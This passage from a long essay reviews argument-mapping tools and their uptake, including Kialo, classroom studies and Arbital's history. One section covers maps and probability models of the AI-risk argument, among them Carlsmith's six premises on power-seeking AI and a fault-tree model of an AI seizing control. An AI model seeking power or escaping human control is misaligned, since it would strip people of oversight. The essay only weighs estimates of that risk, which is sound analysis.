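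Anastasiou and De Liddo take the lack of a difference in the survey as a sign that the structure didn't overload anyone, but a trial of this size could easily miss a modest burden. The participants were also paid, so the trial can't show whether anyone would have taken part without pay. Anastasiou and De Liddo expect an open site to face other problems, including user inertia and the difficulty of getting started with no users.

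De Liddo's group has since had to deal with that question. *A Tale of Struggles* is about moving from a tool that an individual can use to one that is useful to a community, and it proposes evaluating tools at four levels. In *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026), De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum turned to AI as a way to support public deliberation.

### People who wanted the tools to work

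LessWrong should have been a much easier audience for these tools than the general public. Its members like explicit reasoning, many of them can program, and by 2010 the site had already carried posts recommending argument maps. *Debate tools* (2010) describes a member's attempt to use two tools on a question that mattered to them personally, whether to sign up for cryonics (having one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival).

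The first tool was Argunet, a free mapping program from the Institute of Philosophy in Berlin. The tester couldn't find a way to move a box after creating it and gave up.

The second was bCisive, a commercial product then in public testing. It went better, and the tester fairly quickly sorted thoughts about cryonics into a map of questions, evidence, arguments for and against, and "fixes". This was a real help, but the tester stopped there for two reasons. The map needed other people's objections, so there was little point in continuing alone. The program also did nothing with the categories once the user had entered them, so it was little more than a fancy way to draw a diagram.

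The tester suspected that most of the benefit came from the categories and very little from the diagram, so a table or plain text might have worked as well. The report ends by describing an ideal tool, which would calculate how far all the evidence supported the conclusion. It would also have a public part, where a group agreed on the structure of the debate, and a private part, where each person entered their own degrees of belief, so that two people could accept the same map and reach different conclusions.

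Experienced commenters doubted the whole approach. A former competitive debater described taking notes with a four-colour pen and a legal pad, writing each speech in a narrow column so that every reply sat beside the point it answered. The debater advised practising with very simple tools instead of specialised software. Another commenter had followed the field since the 1970s and had managed a failed project in the 1980s to represent computer programs as diagrams. They thought that any useful system must let people be vague at first and become more precise only when challenged, and that existing software was bad at this.

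One person's test is weak evidence about the two programs, and both have had plenty of time to change since. But it shows the start-up problem an enthusiast faces. The tester was willing to do the work, but the benefit depended on other people learning the tool too. When the tester posted the report on a forum, people criticized it in detail without having to learn anything new. The tester also remarked that comments on LessWrong were often more interesting than the posts.

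Members of the effective altruism movement have also discussed why Kialo never caught on with them. One pointed out that people get very little credit on a map for restating a point well or drawing attention to one somebody has already made. A clear new version of an old argument can earn its writer karma and a reputation on a forum, but on a map it is a duplicate that an editor should merge or delete. Removing repetition is much of the reason for having a map, so it will be hard to reward writers for restating arguments without making the map worse for readers.

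As a reader, the same person found it hard to connect Kialo's claims to the research behind them, because entries were short and lacked citations. They also found that some claims had an overwhelming number of objections, that some obvious arguments were missing, and that the votes didn't show which arguments mattered. Beginners would gain the most from a map but are the least likely to care about every nuance.

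Others suggested that most people had never heard of the method, which may be true in general but doesn't explain much about LessWrong. Another explanation was that rationalists already map arguments in conversation through double crux, an exercise in which two people look for a claim that would change both their minds. If so, they kept the part of mapping that helps the two people talking, but without making a permanent record.

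### When a teacher sets the task

Kialo also has a separate version for schools, Kialo Edu. Argument maps have done much better in education than in public debate, and most of the controlled research on them comes from education.

*Charting the field* (2025), a review in *Frontiers in Education*, covers 45 studies of argument mapping in higher education, selected from 490 search results. In the best-known result, from 2004, Tim van Gelder and colleagues found that students' scores on a standard test of critical thinking improved by 20% after a course based on argument mapping. In a larger and more recent study, 190 Chinese undergraduates learning English made maps before writing essays, and their arguments improved.

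These results are encouraging but hard to combine. Students tend to get better at reasoning over a term whatever the method, so a before-and-after gain needs a comparison group. Comparing argument mapping with other ways of teaching also requires effect sizes rather than percentage gains. An effect size measures the improvement against the normal spread of students' scores. The review describes robust evidence as scarce and notes that researchers have run few large controlled experiments. The journal has published a correction to *Charting the Field*, which repeats both the 20% figure and the cautious verdict.

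In experiments by Christopher Dwyer and colleagues, students who made argument maps remembered more than students who wrote summaries, but so did students who made hierarchical outlines. Some of the benefit may therefore not require a diagram, which supports the LessWrong tester's hunch that sorting the material helps more than drawing it.

Van Gelder also found that the results often depend on skilled feedback from an instructor, which teachers frequently don't have time to give, according to the review. Volunteers on a public site are even less likely to get feedback. They also have no deadline or grade, and can leave as soon as the work becomes tedious.

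A more basic reason classroom success doesn't carry over is that students make maps to practise a skill. They benefit from doing the work themselves, so it matters little if the map is incomplete, unread by others or thrown away at the end of term. A reference site needs good maps that other people will read and keep up to date. The classroom studies provide almost no evidence about whether volunteers will do that.

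### Where people kept using the maps

A paying client can make mapping worthwhile even for a beginner. Kim (2002), in *Rearchitecting a Software Platform*, describes using Conklin's mapping method on a large consulting project for TeamSphere Interactive, a small San Francisco company that ran online gaming communities. Kim had little experience with the method but found it extremely valuable and believed it had significantly influenced the outcome. This is only one consultant's opinion of their own project, but it suggests that months of training are not always necessary. The Society Library's Diablo Canyon map also depended on outside funding, in its case a grant.

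A compulsory task can have the same effect. Students make argument maps because a teacher tells them to. Engineers in some industries must produce a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate, and they have software for this that combines diagrams with prose. They would have to write the argument anyway, so the software only has to be better than a long document.

More cases support having a trained facilitator than any other condition, but this has drawbacks. A reporter for Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, attended a workshop where Conklin taught the method. The reporter found the case for it compelling, but noted that it slows meetings and that participants may see the facilitator as a nuisance. It was also unclear whether the method could work outside face-to-face meetings.

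That last doubt matters most for an online platform, where people rarely work on the same page at the same time. Conklin and colleagues still listed collaboration between meetings as an unsolved problem in 2003. The main exception they knew of was an eleven-year case in which people at one organisation added to shared maps over an office network and could talk to each other when a map confused them.

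## Maps and probability models of the AI-risk argument

The people who mapped the argument about AI mostly worked in small teams from published texts, for readers they would never meet. They had no roomful of participants to ask whether a node was right, as a facilitator at a projector does.

### Horn's posters

The first large map of an argument about AI was on paper and covered whether machines can think, not whether they are dangerous. Robert Horn, a political scientist and visiting scholar at Stanford, described it in *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate* (1998). Horn imagined Alan Turing returning from the dead to ask about his 1950 prediction that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. Nobody could have given Turing a short answer, because by Horn's count almost 400 scholars had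 made more than 800 moves in the argument, across nearly 300 journals and books.

Each box on the posters summarizes one published argument, so a single article may fill several boxes. The links between boxes are "supported by", "disputed by" and "interpreted as", which is used when someone recasts an earlier claim. Horn broadly followed Toulmin's model of argument, but sometimes put the warrant and backing inside the claim box, mainly because separate boxes would have cluttered the maps further. "Supported by" covers anything from an experiment to a thought experiment, and the arrows mainly show the reading order. Readers can therefore see who answered whom, but can't work out which conclusions depend on a given premise.

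The team used eleven rules to decide what to include. They picked the earliest or best-known version of each argument and left out authors who were too tentative to pin down. They also included a few outrageous claims for fun. They excluded email and Usenet newsgroups, the internet forums of the day, as too ephemeral, a rule that would exclude most of LessWrong from a map of AI risk.

The work took years. Russell McBride, a philosophy instructor who worked with Horn, reported in 1997 that a team of four had six wall charts and almost 600 claims. *Can Computers Think?*, the announcement of a talk on the finished set, describes seven posters, each three feet by four. The posters contain no verdict, which frustrated many students and scholars.

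Saygin (2001), in *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates*, confirms that Horn's maps were needed because the literature was so scattered that even advanced researchers had trouble finding it. There is less evidence that people used the maps. DebateGraph's *Can computers think?* calls the set a masterpiece, and Open University's *Work on Robert Horn's "Great Debate" Map* describes a visitor who spent a few weeks remodelling it in the university's own program, but both organisations make mapping tools. Horn's best evidence from an ordinary reader comes from a graduate student who thought the maps would have saved 500 hours in the first year of study.

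### A calculator and a collection of findings

Users of The Uncertain Future, the Singularity Institute's web calculator, entered numbers instead of claims. Most of its questions used a log-normal distribution, which suits quantities that people may misjudge by a factor of ten, such as the computing power needed to match a brain. Its FAQ includes the question of whether people get better results by estimating piece by piece than by guessing the whole thing at once, which researchers were still debating many years later.

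In a LessWrong discussion of *The Uncertain Future*, one user described more basic problems. Each number went back to its old value when they clicked on the next box, and after about the sixth question there were no more explanations of what the numbers meant, so the user gave up. The calculator was a Java applet, a small program that runs inside a web page. By 2013, another commenter considered Java in the browser "effectively dead" and asked whether anyone still found the tool useful enough to rebuild.

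AI Impacts divided its work into pages that go out of date more slowly. Each page answers an empirical question and sits under a broader topic. Under timeline surveys, for example, one page reports that 26 technology experts in 2005 gave a median date of 2085 for AI that could do the work of a human brain. Another reports a median of 2050 for human-level AI, from people at a 2011 conference. Neither page needs revising if the forecasts turn out wrong, because each records what people said at the time. The group now keeps its findings in a wiki.

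The hierarchy shows which topic a finding belongs to but not which side of a dispute it supports, so readers have to work out the argument themselves. Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a published exchange with Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares argued that someone who got 90% of the way to designing molecular machines would not get 90% of the benefit. Carlsmith answered with AI Impacts' history of flight, in which the first aeroplanes in 1903 covered only hundreds of feet and engineers took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic.

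### From a diagram of cruxes to a software model

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah put the main disputes among alignment researchers into one diagram. It is built from questions, such as whether the first human-level AI will behave like a single agent with goals, and whether current machine learning can reach human level without fundamental changes. Notes below the diagram cover fifteen such hypotheses, with comments and further reading.

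Arrows point from each possible answer to the scenarios and research approaches it supports. If AI abilities are likely to jump suddenly, for instance, researchers will have fewer chances to learn from mistakes, which strengthens the case for demanding something close to a proof of safety in advance. Cottier and Shah warn that the arrows stand for evidence and loose relations, not logical implication.

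They left out the deliberate misuse of AI and premises that the field already accepted, such as the orthogonality thesis. The map therefore shows mainly the cruxes rather than the full argument. Two researchers could use it to find out why they prefer different projects, but it would not explain to a newcomer why anyone is worried.

More than thirty later posts and comments link to the diagram, about half of them from 2020. Many are literature reviews, newsletters or other mapping projects. One reader tried using the diagram as a rubric for analysing technology companies.

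Fault trees had long given engineers a way to attach probabilities to such diagrams. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that a fault tree starts from an outcome to avoid, such as damage to a reactor core, and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applies this method to an AI that improves itself and seizes control. It takes the model's structure from published work, adds points at which people could intervene, and labels the model version 1.0.

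MTAIR started from Cottier and Shah's cruxes. The team planned to map the hypotheses first, then ask experts for probabilities and use them in calculations. They based the map on an extensive literature review and discussions with experts, which took up most of their effort. Team member Aryeh Englander said in a comment during the project that they hadn't yet got to much of the quantitative part or to formally questioning experts. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, describes only an initial version of the software, well short of a tool that helps someone make a decision.

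### Carlsmith's six premises

The long report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is organized around a much simpler map, a numbered list of six premises about the years up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

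| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
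| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%, and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

The third and fifth premises lower the overall probability most. On the third, Carlsmith thinks developers may make a lot of progress by training systems not to seek power in observable ways, and he expects testing to reveal many problems before deployment. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humanity losing control.

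If both of these premises rise from 40% to 60% and the rest stay the same, the product becomes 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.95, or 11.6%. If both fall to 20% instead, it drops to 1.3%. The high result is nine times the low one, after changes of twenty points either way on two questions where nobody has good data. Carlsmith's tests with low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

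In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. The report still gives the original six probabilities, which multiply to 5%, so readers can't tell which ones changed. A change to the first premise alone can't explain the increase, since even certainty in it would only bring the product to 7.9%.

Some people prefer to enter a range for each uncertain quantity instead of a single figure. *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) does this, then takes the geometric mean of many synthetic forecasts, which is about 1.6%. A critic objected that the geometric mean is the wrong average. The critic is right if the aim is a probability to act on. If you are equally likely to live in a world where the risk is 0.1% and one where it is 20%, your chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 10%, but the geometric mean is only 1.4%.

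The best argument for listing premises is that it helps people locate a disagreement. Carlsmith's appendix has a version with only three premises. It gives a 65% chance that anyone can build the relevant AI systems by 2070, a 35% chance that alignment is difficult, and a 20% chance that deployed misaligned systems would cause a catastrophe, which multiply to 4.6%. Soares gives the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. If Carlsmith adopted only Soares's first figure, the 4.6% would rise to 6%. Adopting only the second would raise it to about 12%, and adopting only the third would raise it to about 22%.

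Soares and Carlsmith differ most about what happens after deployment. Soares doubts that many AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling but notes how strongly people reacted to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Their figures are not perfectly comparable, because Soares was using his own, broader idea of a dangerous system.

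Other writers have reused the list, whose six sentences are much easier to copy into another document than a diagram is. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, with a warning that they are not identical. EA Crux Project's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument* recommends the list because critics can name the premise they reject.

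### Does multiplying stages make the answer too low?

Soares also objected to the method itself, which Yudkowsky had criticised in 2016 under the name "multiple-stage fallacy". Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

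The multiplication is valid, because the probability that A, B and C all happen is the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, times the probability of C given A and B. Mistakes come from the numbers people put in. Yudkowsky thinks people estimate the probability of a late stage from how the world looks today, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened.

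An invented example shows how much dependence between stages can matter. Suppose that each of six stages has a 90% chance of happening if governments are incompetent and a 10% chance if they are competent, and that both cases are equally likely. Each stage then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6%. But the true chance that all six happen is about 27%, which is half of 0.9 to the sixth power plus a negligible amount from the competent case. Multiplying the 50% chances gives the wrong answer because each stage that happens is evidence about the later ones. Once the first stage has happened, governments are probably incompetent, so the chance of the second is 82%. If the first five have happened, the chance of the sixth is 90%.

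Another probability error is to overlook other possible routes to the same outcome. The product covers only the listed route, so it is a lower bound on the outcome's probability, as Carlsmith says of his own estimate.

The objection also holds that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. If they give every stage about 50%, the combined probability of *n* stages will be about 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, whatever the subject. Soares calculates that this gives about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and worries that Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two.

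Whoever writes the list of conditions also chooses which outcome requires all of them to hold. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put humanity's chance of survival at 22.5%.

Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, so the claim that they would survive "only" with all three is itself a doubtful premise. He also said that some claims do require many things to be true, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. If one factor drives several stages, he would make that factor a premise. He adds in his report that reducing an argument to very few premises can hide how much it assumes.

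Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman answered that his figures were already conditional and that he had looked for other ways it could work and found none nearly as likely. He wanted to see how the method had performed before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, offered some evidence of its performance, recalling that the top forecasters used it all the time, but this is only one person's recollection.

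*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that the bias can also go the other way. If someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest 10%, the chance of at least one is 65%. If the right figure for each is 2%, the chance is 18%.

In a small test on himself, Soares put quick numbers on Carlsmith's six premises and got 69%, compared with 77% for a list of three. He had predicted this drop and chose the numbers himself, so the test is weak evidence. Carlsmith got about 5% from both lists, but that doesn't prove much either, because he had deliberately made them consistent.

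The dispute flared up again over Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated the risk in five stages:

- a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents
- a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe
- a 70% chance that better methods work if it doesn't
- a 60% chance that people shut the systems down after a near miss
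- a 20% chance that the systems can't defeat humanity anyway

The chance that all five safeguards fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the list leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people gradually losing influence. Harms also showed how arbitrary the stages can be. If you split the next century into years and give humanity a 99% chance of surviving each one, you get a 63% chance that humanity dies out within the century.

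Yudkowsky advises people never to reason in stages. That goes too far. He offers no evidence that people do better when they guess the total directly, and a direct guess has no parts for anyone to dispute. The wiki page *Multiple stage fallacy* on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for researchers, is more careful. It repeats the argument but calls the fallacy "purported".

### Why most of the maps stayed at their first version

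Much of the reasoning behind a map never gets written down. Within a few months of the 2019 diagram's publication, a commenter asked about one of its arrows and suggested a different target. Cottier was no longer certain why the arrow was there. He saw the commenter's point but thought the suggested connection was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". He readily corrected an outdated term in the notes but didn't want to move the boxes, because that would tangle the arrows.

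Outsiders find it even harder to make changes. The reader who was analysing technology companies returned to *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* in October 2021 with a list of arrows that seemed to be missing. This reader started to rebuild the diagram in software that could calculate with it, but stopped because it felt wrong to rework someone's project without talking to them first. The reader asked whether there was a more recent version to start from, and suspected that Cottier and Shah's tools had made quick revisions difficult. Cottier had told another commenter that he was still working on maps, but in his spare time.

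AI kept changing after these maps and models were published. One of the 2019 hypotheses assumes that AI systems generally lack broad capabilities, which was reasonable then but is plainly out of date now. Rewording it would be quick, but the answer also affects how likely the other scenarios are, so someone would have to recheck every arrow that leads away from it. Horn's team would have had to print new posters, and the Singularity Institute would have had to rewrite its calculator for modern browsers. In each case, a small group would have had to redo the work for readers who had already seen the first version.

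Most of the newer maps were started from scratch. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the steps from hazard to harm for six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. The Longterm Wiki, which language models write, is also new. Users of *Singularity Possibilities Map* answer about 20 questions and reach one of 28 futures, with a story about how events would reach someone in their profession. It is the closest to a successor to The Uncertain Future, but its users get the kind of single vivid story that Rayhawk and colleagues had hoped to replace with probabilities.

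Specialists haven't settled on a shared model either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 paper that came out of a workshop, reports that they still dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters. Analysts usually handle these disputes by discussing them in prose or describing several scenarios, and seldom put explicit probabilities into a model.

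## Arbital: linked explanations, and why the project ended

Arbital's founders wanted many people to write and revise its pages, so that the site would not depend on a few mapmakers. Yudkowsky set out this aim in a vision statement on Arbital, where he wrote that he had been trying to explain complicated subjects since he was 15, first in long essays and later in linked blog posts, and had usually failed. He thought Wikipedia was good for looking up the population of Melbourne but poor at teaching Bayes' rule, because its readers start from different levels. An explanation that suits a programmer is too hard for a high-school student, and one that suits the student bores a mathematician. Adding more pages helps only if readers can find the ones that suit them.

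Yudkowsky also wanted people to have each argument once, instead of repeating it all over the internet. Arbital was eventually meant to keep every branch of an argument in one place and show who believed what.

### Four plans in three years

Andreev turned the idea down in 2014, after finding so many dead projects like it. He changed his mind in January 2015, while searching unsuccessfully for a startup idea. He trusted Yudkowsky's track record, and thought that at worst he would build a tool useful only to Yudkowsky. Most of what outsiders know about the next three years comes from *Arbital postmortem*, which Andreev wrote in January 2018. He warns that his memory for dates is poor, but Yudkowsky and the two other team members reviewed the text.

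Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. By the summer of 2015, they had a plan with five parts, to build in roughly this order:

- explanations, which would make Arbital a better Wikipedia
- debate, through blogs and comments
- notifications, to tell people about new pages and replies
- rating, to find the good pages and resist people who tried to cheat
- karma, to decide what each user could do

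Later that year Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document describing the whole design. Andreev guesses that the team built about 15% of it. They thought the rating system alone might replace Yelp, the review site for restaurants and shops.

When Andreev showed people an early version in April 2015, they told him it seemed interesting but perhaps not for them. The team opened a private version to MIRI's staff at the end of the year, but many months passed before anyone there except Yudkowsky began to use it.

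The team mainly wanted to explain AI safety, but they feared that a site full of AI-safety pages, mostly by Yudkowsky, would never become a respected general reference. When Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016, the team switched to intuitive explanations of mathematics. They invited writers, held a writing party and ran a chat channel with the help of Eric Bruylant, who had worked with the Wikipedia community. During this period, the site had a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 readers a day.

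In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. At about the same time, Andreev, Rogstad and Zolayvar concluded that things were going badly and decided to choose the features themselves, occasionally asking Yudkowsky for advice. After deliberating for about a month, they gave up on mathematics and went straight to debate, building the site around claims that users could vote on.

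They had high hopes for this version. LessWrong was in decline, and a draft announcement, *Arbital as single conversational locus*, predicts that its administrators would eventually archive it and make Arbital the official replacement. But the team planned to admit people only a few at a time. In comments on the draft, a colleague advised against describing the change as a new vision, because it was "pretty important PR-wise" not to present the mathematics as a failure. (LessWrong's own relaunch soon removed the need for a replacement.)

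Andreev burned out at the beginning of 2017 and took a month off. He came back convinced that most people who wanted better online debate would not put in effort to get it. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with the existing plan, and left.

Andreev spent the rest of the year on a second Arbital, a blogging network for mathematicians, who had no good software for blogging with formulas. Each user could run separate channels for separate interests. He emailed more than 100 mathematics bloggers and got many enthusiastic replies. But from about the summer he was often unable to write code, and he gave up at the end of the year, when the software was about 70% finished.

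### How Arbital chose what to read next

The reading path was Arbital's most original feature. Authors listed which requisites each page required and which it taught, and Arbital recorded whether each user knew, didn't know or wanted each requisite. The software used both to produce an ordered list of pages for the user to read.

An invented set of four pages shows how it worked.

| Page | Requires | Teaches |
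|---|---|---|
| Probability | Nothing | Probability |
| Odds | Probability | Odds |
| Conditional probability | Probability | Conditional probability |
| Bayes' rule | Odds and conditional probability | Bayes' rule |

Suppose Ana and Ben both want to learn Bayes' rule. Ana knows none of the material. Ben has taken a statistics course and marked probability and conditional probability as known, but he has never used odds.

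For Ana, the software finds a page that teaches Bayes' rule, but the page requires odds and conditional probability. She knows neither, so the software adds a page for each. Both of those require probability, so it adds that page too. It then sorts the list so that each page comes after the pages it depends on: Probability, Odds, Conditional probability, Bayes' rule. Odds and Conditional probability could go in either order.

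For Ben, the software leaves out conditional probability and adds only the page on odds. That page requires probability, which he already knows, so he reads Odds and then Bayes' rule. If a friend sent Ana and Ben the same link, she would get four pages and he would get two.

The reading order was only as good as the information authors gave about their pages. If the odds page's author forgot to list probability as a requirement, Ana might have to read about odds before probability. If two pages required each other, the software chose arbitrarily which to put first.

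If someone then writes a second page on conditional probability that has no requirements, it would probably replace the old one in Ana's path, because the software generally preferred pages with fewer requirements. Arbital's help page on paths told disappointed authors that this was "technically a feature", since two pages that teach the same requisite should be interchangeable. It is hard to write explanations that are interchangeable. If the old page introduced a diagram that the Bayes page uses, Ana will now reach the Bayes page without having seen it.

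Yudkowsky wrote Arbital's *Bayes' rule* guide to show the system working. Readers choose one of four descriptions of what they want. Those who want a basic understanding get three pages, those who also want the wider implications get eight, and those who want everything get twelve. Readers who are comfortable with algebra and in a hurry get a single page. The three longer paths start with the same three pages, so they differ mainly in how far they go. Authors could also vary the text within a page. An overview on Arbital gives the example of replacing formulas with words for people who don't read logic.

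It was hard to find out what readers knew. In a discussion under Arbital's main page on *Bayes' rule*, a commenter named Joe objected to sorting people by whether they were "bad at math", because some people are afraid of math while others have never put much effort into it and would happily use a calculator to multiply two numbers. Joe suggested showing readers a few problems and asking whether they understood what the problems meant.

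In an undated wish list, *List of Eliezer's current most desired fixes and features*, Yudkowsky accepted that users don't want to mark what they understand. He proposed counting a page as learned once the reader had scrolled to the end, but Arbital would then have been unable to distinguish readers who understood the page from those who reached the end confused.

The team spent months adjusting the path feature on about 30 pages. Andreev thinks this went on far too long, partly because Yudkowsky was never satisfied with the result. With so few pages, readers rarely had more than one way to reach a concept, so the team could not settle its design disagreements by watching readers. It needed many more writers before it could tell whether the feature was any good.

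### Lenses, links and claims

Lenses, the alternative versions of a page, were a simpler way to serve different readers. Arbital's help page on lenses gives the example of a wordy explanation of uncountability, to which someone might add a short formal definition for mathematicians.

A lens could also replace a bad page. In the help page's example, a rambling article on the cartoon *Rick and Morty* has 150 likes. Someone writes a new version as a lens, which gets 200 likes in a week and soon becomes the main page. Users were supposed to make small improvements in the existing page. If they disagreed with a page's conclusion, for example about the cause of global warming, they were supposed to vote against it or write a separate page rather than a lens.

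Hovering over a green link on Arbital showed a summary of the linked page, so readers could check an unfamiliar term without leaving the page they were on. Arbital's guide for authors advised them not to make a concept a requisite if readers could pick it up from the summary, which kept reading paths short. A red link marked a concept that nobody had explained yet.

Both features had problems. On a phone, the pop-up summary covered the page and didn't show how to open the link, and Yudkowsky complained that Arbital in effect had no working links on mobile. Red links and short placeholder pages also tempted people to start by listing everything they might explain. Arbital's guide for authors reports that Yudkowsky had tried this and found it "wasn't actually much fun". It recommends picking one small explanation that the writer can finish in less than a year.

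Readers could vote on two kinds of claims on Arbital. In the feature overview's examples, they would give a probability to "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer" and a degree of approval to "Countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin". They could see how each named user had voted. Liking a page was separate from voting and meant that the page did its job well, so a reader could like a careful argument and vote against its conclusion.

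Bloggers could use the same claim in several posts, which would gather the votes and discussion in one place. Andreev said in the comments on *What's up with Arbital?*, a 2017 status report, that the team had considered arranging debates as trees of arguments and rebuttals, as argument maps do. They ruled it out almost from the start because such trees are hard to read and take a lot of work to maintain. He called the claims "moderately successful" but gave no figures.

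These features made more work for writers. Andreev estimated that a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write. The author then had to add summaries and requisites, and perhaps other lenses. The main page was supposed to be the most technical version, so an author who began with an easy explanation had to move it into a lens and write a harder one.

Arbital's help index also lists quality grades from "stub" to "A-Class", dozens of labels for pages that needed work, and three user ranks (trusted user, reviewer and arbiter). Wikipedia has a similar system, but it has thousands of active editors to run it, while Arbital had about a dozen.

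### Why it ended

Andreev's main explanation is that too few people were willing to write. Nearly everyone he asked liked the idea of intuitive mathematics explanations, but it took him some time to realise that they wanted to read them rather than write them. Similarly, people who were excited about a debate platform imagined someone else doing the writing, while they read some of it and perhaps left a comment. He didn't blame them, because he wasn't willing to write either.

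In a comment on the postmortem, one person the team had asked to write in 2016 explained why they had barely contributed. Writing a few pages of a longer path meant relying on other people's possibly bad explanations and matching how they presented the subject, while writing the whole path meant remembering at every step what an imaginary reader had already learned. The commenter found it much easier to answer one person's question on Stack Exchange. Both complaints are about writing in linked pieces, so better software would not have removed them.

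Yudkowsky disagreed that Arbital had tested his idea. He replied in the comments that the full design included incentives for writers, which the team ran out of time to build, and that he had never predicted that any version they did build would attract many users. This fits the original plan, in which karma came last. The help pages did promise authors karma for pages that other users liked, so he presumably meant something more elaborate than a karma score.

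This defence is hard to assess. Two commenters asked Yudkowsky what the incentives were, but he didn't describe them in that discussion. Andreev thought too much of the design existed only in Yudkowsky's head for anyone else to build the product to his satisfaction. Someone else who had worked at Arbital agreed that several long conversations with him were not enough to understand it. Yudkowsky may still have been right that incentives would have brought in writers. But if only he can tell whether a product follows the design, other people can't learn much from its failure.

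Several commenters thought the team could have discovered the shortage of writers much sooner. One with startup experience suggested asking people to write explanations before building anything, and putting a sample guide on a plain web page that would take about a week to code. Andreev now thinks he should have shown people detailed mockups of the screens, then recruited bloggers who already had readers. At the time, Yudkowsky argued that users couldn't give meaningful feedback until they had used the product.

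Yudkowsky had a point, because people's opinions were misleading. The maths site got plenty of praise from people who would never write for it. For a useful test, the team would have had to ask people for a finished page instead of an opinion. If everyone had refused, Yudkowsky could still have answered that they would write once the incentives existed. A small test would have shown the team that they shouldn't spend two years on the version they built, but it could not have settled the argument about the full design.

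The team also lost a lot of time because it was unclear who controlled the product. Yudkowsky was officially an adviser, but for the first year and a half he decided which features to build and how. He often overruled the others, though Andreev says he always had a decent reason, and they frequently had to wait for him because he wasn't in the office every day. Some features suited only his needs, and some even he didn't use. After the other three took over, they shared responsibility for the product and spent a long time debating minor details. Progress was slow under both arrangements, so Yudkowsky's control was not the only problem. Andreev concluded that each area needs one person who is ultimately responsible for it, and that whoever runs a project should never do anything that doesn't make sense to them.

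The site was also difficult to join and use. When Andreev published his status report, readers told him they had failed to create an account or had heard about a waiting list. By default, people could only propose comments, which the page's owner had to approve. Some pages took up to 30 seconds to load. One reader used Facebook to answer a post by Rogstad because Arbital had no box to type in.

The restrictions were partly deliberate. The team announced on Arbital that it would grow "slowly and carefully via invites" to protect the quality of discussion. Andreev admitted that the team had worried about trolls too early. But he doubted that openness would have helped much, because the team had already approached active bloggers who were keen on the platform, and it expected less enthusiastic people to respond even less.

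That isn't a safe assumption, because people often start contributing to a wiki when they find a mistake they can fix at once, and a list of keen bloggers doesn't include them. It is also unclear how hard the team tried to find readers. One commenter thought Yudkowsky could have multiplied the readership ten or a hundred times by sharing one essay a month on Facebook, and believed he was deliberately holding back until the product was ready. Andreev recalls that Yudkowsky did promote the mathematics version on Facebook.

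Nobody in these discussions disputes that the versions the team built attracted too few writers. This happened with both mathematics and debate, so the choice of subject is probably not the whole reason. We can't tell from this history which change would have attracted enough writers, because the team changed the subject, the product and the leadership within a few months, and kept the site partly closed throughout. Poor management explains why the team built things slowly, but it doesn't explain as well why most people who could already write on a working site chose not to.

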